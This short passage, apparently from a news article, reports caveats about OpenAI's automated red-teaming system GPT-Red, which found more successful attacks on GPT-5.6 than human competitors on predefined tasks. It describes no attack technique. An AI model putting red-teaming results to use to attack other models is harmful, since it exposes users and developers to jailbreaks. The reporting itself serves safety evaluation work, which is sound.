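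OpenAI made these measurements on its own model, and we can't tell from them whether GPT‑5.6 gives fewer harmful replies in conversation. GPT‑Red also found more successful attacks than the human competitors did, but on tasks that people had already defined. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT‑Red would not try.
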